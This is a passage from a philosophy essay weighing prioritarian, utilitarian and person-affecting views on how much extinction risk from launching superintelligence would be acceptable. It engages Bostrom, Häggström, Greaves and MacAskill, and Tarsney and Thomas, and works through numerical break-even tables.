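The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls Bostrom's restriction to existing people a "deniability clause". He thinks it lets Bostrom publish an argument for racing ahead and then disown the conclusion as a mere calculation. On the forum LessWrong, where Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the user habryka objected that the paper often states conclusions without the assumptions they rest on. For example, it calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence without mentioning whose interests count.

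Bostrom replied that he doesn't claim this perspective is the correct one, but that it might be one part of a more complex view, and he thinks it is worth working out what each part implies. That approach is reasonable, but habryka is right about the wording. The surgery analogy depends on leaving out future people, and the ex post figures show that it also depends on how we treat risk.

Jan Kulveit, another participant in the discussion, objected that a count of healthy years leaves out things people care about, such as their children having good lives, the world not ending and living in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that he had considered concern for family. Parents might want a delay for their children's sake, but adult children might want to hurry for the sake of their ageing parents, so he expects these effects to roughly cancel out. He agreed that a wish for humanity to survive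 would need a separate analysis.

Häggström's main complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. A surgeon needs the patient's agreement, and Häggström thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence. He expects the average person would think it absurd to be offered a thousand-year life at a 20% risk of death, or even a 1% risk. When Kulveit also raised the patient's wishes, Bostrom replied that an analysis can inform a decision without settling who should make it.

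Häggström cites no survey, but suppose he is right about the average person. On a well-being scale based on judgements about gambles, someone who refuses a 1% risk of immediate death in exchange for 1,400 years values those years at most about 1% more than their remaining 40. Few people who believed the offer would value a long and healthy life so little. A refusal would more likely express disbelief, concern for others or a view about who has the right to gamble with everyone's life. Neither version of prioritarianism takes account of that last view, since both consider only how well off people are or can expect to be, not whether they consent to the gamble.

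### Killing most people for certain

Another objection uses a footnote in which Bostrom allows the risk figure to mean the share of humanity expected to die. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that the first model would then also favour killing 97% of people for certain (just under the exact limit of 97.1%) if this gave the remaining 3% another 1,400 years. The commenter considers that horrible and argues that a 97% chance of killing everyone is no better.

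Bostrom replied that the model shows when life expectancy would rise, not which risks are acceptable. He also said that killing people may differ morally from letting technology progress. Finally, if a lottery chose the survivors, everyone would have an equal chance but the outcomes would be extremely unequal, which some egalitarians would mind.

Neither kind of prioritarian can use the last reply, because both ignore whether people share a fate. If the victims are chosen at random, ex ante prioritarians accept both deals, while ex post prioritarians who use −1/w reject both. Fleurbaey's method treats the deals differently. With −1/w and a population of 30-year-olds who would otherwise die at 70, it permits a 97% risk that everyone dies together but rules out any plan that is certain to kill more than 42% of them. Someone who finds the two deals equally bad has a reason to prefer ex post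 prioritarianism to ex ante prioritarianism or Fleurbaey's method.

### Could people live longer without superintelligence?

Several commenters objected that Bostrom's comparison leaves out other ways to extend life, such as research on ageing. Bostrom does consider a breakthrough in that research, and thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer launch if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, and his main results assume it won't happen. He told the commenters that progress has been slow so far, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

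An alternative like this would make a greater difference to ex post prioritarians. If ordinary medicine would let today's 30-year-olds live to 150, the highest risk an ex ante prioritarian could accept would fall from 97% to 91%. With −1/w, the ex post limit would fall from 42% to 18%.

### Would the poor get the extra years?

Bostrom's argument for speed assumes that the worse off would share in the benefits. He notes that the country or company that leads AI development might gain more than others, but says that questions about who benefits are outside the scope of his paper. One commenter asked what would happen if only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires lived 1,400 years. Averaged over eight billion people, that would add less than five hours to life expectancy.

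Existing medicine doesn't reach everyone equally, which gives some reason to worry that treatments developed by superintelligence wouldn't either. Life expectancy at birth differs by 25 years between the richest and poorest countries, and the gap would probably be smaller if access to medicine were equal. Bostrom himself observes that new treatments need long trials and then more time to spread around the world. But superintelligence might make treatment so cheap that even a slightly generous government or company would provide it to everyone. We can't tell from past technologies which is more likely.

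Suppose again that everyone is 30 and would otherwise die at 70. If the launch fails, it kills everyone. If it succeeds, only some people get another 1,400 years and the rest still die at 70. The table, an added illustration, shows the highest acceptable risk, using −1/w for both versions of prioritarianism.

| Who gets the extra years | Utilitarian | Ex ante | Ex post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 97% | 97% | 42% |
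| One person in ten, chosen by lottery after the launch | 77% | 77% | 7% |
| One person in ten, known beforehand | 77% | 17% | 7% |

If people know beforehand that only the rich will benefit, the launch no longer improves everyone's prospects. Nine people in ten would risk 40 years of life and could gain nothing. Ex ante Pareto then doesn't support the gamble, however small the risk, and ex ante prioritarians become far more cautious than utilitarians. Allocating the benefits by lottery would restore their willingness to take the risk, because everyone would have a chance, even though nine people in ten would still get nothing. A lottery wouldn't make ex post prioritarians any more willing to gamble.

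Even the last two rows may be too favourable, since they assume that the people left out would live as well as they do now. The LessWrong user cousin_it worries that a few powerful people might use superintelligence to dominate everyone else permanently. A launch that went well for its owners could then leave the rest of humanity worse off than before, or even worse off than if they had died. Another participant replied that the powerful would have no economic reason to keep servants once machines could do everything better, though this doesn't rule out cruelty or neglect.

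How people would share the benefits therefore matters to both kinds of prioritarian before any launch. In this example, if a government could guarantee the treatment to everyone rather than to a known tenth of the population, the highest acceptable risk would rise from 17% to 97% for ex ante prioritarians and from 7% to 42% for ex post prioritarians.

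## What changes when people who may never be born are counted?

Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent the birth of everyone who would have lived later. The calculations so far leave these later people out, as Bostrom does when he counts only people who already exist. The basic idea of prioritarianism doesn't settle whether to include them, because someone who never lives may have no level of well-being. To count future people, prioritarians need a further rule for comparing populations of different sizes.

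### What does a new life add?

The simplest such rule is total prioritarianism, which *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen 2023) defines as the sum of everyone's g-scores, where g(0) = 0. Someone who never exists adds nothing, while a life above zero makes the world better and a life below zero makes it worse.

Adler uses a more general formula, which subtracts a constant for each person who exists:

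Value of an outcome = Σᵢ ( g(wᵢ) − g(c) )

Under total prioritarianism, c is the level of a life exactly as good for the person as never existing. Under critical-level prioritarianism, c is the level at which adding a life makes the world neither better nor worse, and this level may be higher. People who exist whatever we do contribute the same constant to every option, so it cancels out and the earlier results still hold.

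Mogensen observes that total prioritarians have a gloomier view of the future than total utilitarians. Because g flattens as wellbeing rises, a life below zero lowers the total by more than a life equally far above zero raises it. Negative numbers have no real square root, so we can illustrate this with g(w) = √(w + 100) − 10. A life at 50 then adds 2.25 and a life at −50 subtracts 2.93. If all future lives were of these two kinds, a total utilitarian would want humanity to continue as long as more than half of them were good. A total prioritarian would require about 57%. With −1/w adjusted in the same way, a bad life counts three times as much as a good one, and the requirement rises to 75%.

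If nearly all future lives will be good, this makes little difference. But Mogensen counts every being that matters morally, including animals, and a future with a lot of factory farming might not meet the stricter requirement.

Total prioritarians also face a sharper form of what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that an enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose members flourish. With the square root and c = 0, ten people at level 1 count as much as one person at level 100, whereas a total utilitarian would need a hundred people at level 1. A higher critical level avoids this result, but then adding some people whose lives are worth living makes the world worse. If c were 25, this would be true of anyone who would live at level 9. Adler doesn't choose between the two rules.

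### Does priority to the worse off weaken the case for the far future?

Suppose that another 1,000 people will live after the 1,000 in the original example, all at level 100, unless the catastrophe happens. With the square root and c = 0, an ex post prioritarian counts the 1% risk to these future lives as a further loss of 100. This raises the break-even number of present victims from 24 to 74. For utilitarians, it rises from 43.5 to 106, more than the number of disadvantaged people in the example.

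The real number of future people could be far larger. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) cite a scenario in which humanity stays on Earth for another million years, with 100 trillion people still to be born, over 10,000 for each person now alive. If conscious digital minds spread through the galaxy, the figure could be 10⁴⁵. Greaves and MacAskill argue that in our most important decisions, the best options are those that do the most for the far future.

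They make the argument for total utilitarians first, then extend it to other views. They argue that risk aversion would strengthen the case, because the policies they have in mind reduce the risk of catastrophe. They add in one sentence that similar remarks apply, with small changes, to ex post prioritarianism. They also point out that people who see nothing bad in the absence of future lives could still care about AI, because it might determine how well a large future population lives rather than whether there is one.

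We can test the extension to ex post prioritarianism with added figures. Suppose a future person will have a wellbeing of 100 if AI goes well and some lower level if it goes badly. The table shows how many present harms, each lowering a victim's wellbeing from 25 to 9, would together be as bad as that person's loss.

| Level if AI goes badly | Utilitarian | Ex post, square root | Ex post, −1/w |
|---|---|---|---|
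| 25 | 4.7 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 5.7 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 6.2 | 4.5 | 13.9 |

The same figures apply to extinction if we read the left-hand column as c, because a life that never happens then counts as a loss of g(100) − g(c).

Priority to the worse off usually weakens the case, contrary to what the comparison with risk aversion suggests. With −1/w, it strengthens the case only if the bad future would leave people below 2.25. But even the lowest figure in the table is about one-eleventh of the utilitarian figure beside it, and that reduction matters little when future people outnumber present ones by more than 10,000 to one. If 100 trillion people are still to come, a policy that reduces the chance of a bad future by one in a million improves 100 million lives in expectation. If each improvement counts as much as 0.4 present harms, the policy outweighs harms to about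 40 million present victims.

Greaves and MacAskill's conclusion therefore holds on the ex post version if we can shift the odds at all. They give an example of beliefs that imply we couldn't shift them enough. Someone might expect 100 trillion future people, put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.001% and think that a billion dollars would reduce that risk by one part in 100,000. Spending on AI safety would then save 0.001 lives per $100, compared with 0.025 for mosquito nets. Greaves and MacAskill consider these beliefs unreasonable. The forecasts discussed earlier support them on the size of the risk, but it is much harder to check what a billion dollars would achieve.

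The largest estimates assume digital minds, and total prioritarians would welcome such minds even as replacements for us. If g is the square root, ten minds with 100 times a person's well-being score 100 times as much as that person. A view called group prioritarianism tries to avoid welcoming replacement by applying g to the total well-being of each group, so that benefits to a worse-off group count for more. If digital minds turn resources into well-being 1,000 times as efficiently as humans do, the best division gives humans about 0.1% of all resources with the square root and half with the logarithm. On this view, once both groups exist, replacing humanity entirely would make things worse. But these results depend on how we draw the groups. If every individual is a separate group, the view becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if all humans form a single group, disadvantaged humans have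 no priority over other humans.

### Should it matter how the dead fared?

Large numbers of future people have this much influence because total prioritarianism adds up a separate contribution from each life. Average utilitarianism instead ranks outcomes by people's average well-being, so the effect of adding a person depends on how well off everyone else is. In an example of Adler's, Brayden has a well-being of 40 and Cindy has 10, so adding Antonio at 30 raises the average. If Brayden had 100 and Cindy had 60, adding Antonio at 30 would lower it, although his existence makes no difference to either of them. As with Fleurbaey's method, how bad extinction would be can then depend on how well people lived thousands of years ago.

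Tarsney and Thomas (2020) show in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that this dependence can bring average utilitarianism closer to views that add up lives. If a huge "background population" exists whatever we do, adding people barely changes average well-being, and the change is nearly proportional to the number of people added times the gap between their average well-being and the background population's.

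In one example, ten billion people are alive and 10¹⁷ more will follow if we avoid a catastrophe. The present generation has an average well-being of 1, and the future people would have 2. We can either avoid the catastrophe or raise the present generation to 1.5. With no background population, an average utilitarian considers avoiding the catastrophe about twice as valuable as the improvement. With a background population of 10¹³ whose average well-being is zero, avoiding the catastrophe is about 4,000 times as valuable, and with 10²⁰ it is about 40 million times as valuable. The smaller background population is a cautious estimate for mammals that have already lived, with each counted for less because of its smaller brain and shorter life.

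A total prioritarian who uses the square root would get a figure of about 63 million whatever the background. This is higher than 40 million because the present generation is already at level 1, where the square root is flatter than it is near zero.

Tarsney and Thomas also prove that several egalitarian views come to resemble prioritarianism when the background population is large. One of these views ranks populations by their equally distributed equivalent, as Fleurbaey's method does. This result affects the earlier question of whether it matters that people die together. They estimate that about 100 billion humans have ever lived, or roughly 13 dead people for each living one. We can illustrate the effect by adding 13,000 dead people, each assumed to have had a lifetime level of 9, to the original 1,000-person example.

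| When everyone shares one fate | Break-even number without the dead | Break-even number with the dead |
|---|---|---|
| Ex post prioritarian | 24 | 24 |
| Fleurbaey's method | 18 | 23 |
| Square root of the total | 28 | 25 |
| −1 divided by the total | 48 | 27 |

Including the dead removes most of the disagreement about shared fates. Including animals that have already lived would remove even more.

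We could instead ignore anyone our choices can't affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that we would then be trying to improve only part of the world, and that two people with the same values and information could work against each other because they live at different times. Adler prefers rules under which counting unaffected people makes no difference. He finds it odd to ignore the dead when a policy leaves the future population unchanged, but to estimate their well-being when the policy might change that population. Total and critical-level prioritarianism both avoid this.

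### What can a person who may never exist expect?

Adler extends only the ex post version to uncertain populations. In each outcome we add up g(w) − g(c) for the people who exist, then take the expected value, so we never need to assign a wellbeing level to someone who doesn't exist. Gustafsson points out that ex ante prioritarians need such a level to calculate a possible person's expected wellbeing.

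The obvious way to count people who may never be born is to treat non-existence as zero well-being. Suppose a possible person has a one-in-a-million chance of a life at 100 and otherwise never exists. An ex ante prioritarian takes the square root of the person's expected well-being, 0.0001, and gets 0.01. An ex post prioritarian takes the square root of 100 and multiplies it by the one-in-a-million chance, which gives 0.00001. The chance of life therefore counts a thousand times as much ex ante as ex post.

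For small risks to existing people, the ex ante weight was lower than the ex post weight, because their expected well-being lies where the square root function is fairly flat. But someone who will probably never be born has an expected well-being close to zero, where the function is extremely steep, so ex ante prioritarians in effect treat merely possible people as the worst off of all.

Almost everyone in the distant future is merely possible today, because who is born depends on which couples meet and when they conceive. The next table gives the break-even number of present victims, using the square root for both versions of prioritarianism. It again assumes that exactly 1,000 future people will live at 100 if there is no catastrophe, but varies the chance that any particular possible person will be one of them.

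| Each possible person's chance of being born if there is no catastrophe | Utilitarian | Ex post | Ex ante |
|---|---|---|---|
| *No future people counted* | *43.5* | *24* | *18* |
| Certain | 106 | 74 | 43 |
| One in a thousand | 106 | 74 | 810 |
| One in a million | 106 | 74 | 25,000 |

Ex ante prioritarians still give the most weight to the present victims if the identities of the future people are settled. But if each possible person has a one-in-a-million chance of being born, they choose to remove the extinction risk even if AI would harm all 100 disadvantaged people. The number of future people is the same in both cases, but spreading the same total chance of life over more possible people raises the ex ante score. If the score uses the square root of each person's expected wellbeing, this increase has no limit.

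A function with a finite slope at zero limits this effect. For example, if g(w) = √(w + 1) − 1, a future life at 100 counts for at most 50 ex ante, compared with about 9 ex post. As the number of possible people grows and each becomes less likely to be born, an ex ante prioritarian begins to treat future people much as a total utilitarian would, but gives every unit of their well-being the priority due to someone at zero.

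The pessimism that Mogensen describes also disappears on the ex ante version. If a possible person is equally likely to be born with a well-being level of 50 or −50, the expected level is zero, so this prospect doesn't change the total, whereas an ex post prioritarian would count it as bad.

### Can ex ante prioritarians avoid this?

If Gustafsson is right to doubt that non-existence has a level of wellbeing, we can't count it as zero, and the thousandfold difference doesn't arise. But then ex ante prioritarians can't assess a policy that affects whether future people exist. Gustafsson thinks this is a general problem for ex ante approaches.

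Another approach is to ask how well a person can expect to live if they exist. In *Priority or equality for possible people?*, Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2016) combine this conditional expectation with the wellbeing people actually end up with, in an egalitarian view. Jake Nebel (2017) replies in *Priority, not equality, for possible people* by proposing "person-affecting prioritarianism". Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey consider choices that change who will exist but not how many people will, whereas extinction reduces the number. The conditional expectation on its own would also not reflect the risk of extinction, since someone whose wellbeing would be 100 if born has a conditional expectation of 100 however likely extinction is.

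An ex ante prioritarian could correct this by multiplying each person's score by their chance of existing:

Chance of existing × ( g(expected well-being if they exist) − g(c) )

This gives the same results as before for people who already exist. With c = 0, a one-in-a-million chance of a life at 100 counts for 0.00001, as it does ex post. In the 1,000-person example, the break-even number for ex ante prioritarians becomes 68, however likely each possible person is to be born. This is again lower than the number for ex post prioritarians (74) or utilitarians (106).

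The corrected formula can conflict with ex ante Pareto if non-existence counts as zero well-being. Suppose the choice is between an even chance of being born to a life at 100 and the certainty of a life at 26. Using the square root, the formula gives 5 to the first and about 5.1 to the second, so it favours the certain life. But if non-existence counts as zero, the person's expected well-being is 50 with the even chance and 26 with the certain life. An ex ante prioritarian who uses the formula must therefore either deny that non-existence has a level of well-being or stop applying ex ante Pareto to people who may never exist. Denying that non-existence has a level seems more reasonable, because someone who is never born isn't there to be badly off.

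Ex ante prioritarians could also count only people who will exist whatever we choose. When the choice is whether to prevent extinction, these are the people already alive, so the break-even number goes back to 18. The general idea behind such "person-affecting" views, as Greaves and MacAskill describe it, is that an outcome can't be worse unless it is worse for somebody.

But this restriction leaves out too much if AI would shape the future rather than end it. Suppose one policy leads to a future in which everyone has a wellbeing level of 9, and another leads to a future in which everyone has a level of 100. After a few generations, entirely different people would probably be born under each policy. Since none of them would exist under both, the restricted view would give their wellbeing no weight and imply that there is nothing wrong with the worse future.

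Greaves and MacAskill mention a "wide" person-affecting view that avoids this by pairing people across the two futures, regardless of who they are, and comparing their levels of wellbeing. If one future has more people, the extra people have no partner, so preventing their existence doesn't count as a loss. On this view, future people add nothing to the case against extinction, but a future in which people live at 9 rather than 100 is worse for every pair. An ex ante or ex post prioritarian who adopted it could give present victims the same weight against extinction as before and still give great weight to keeping AI from making the future worse.
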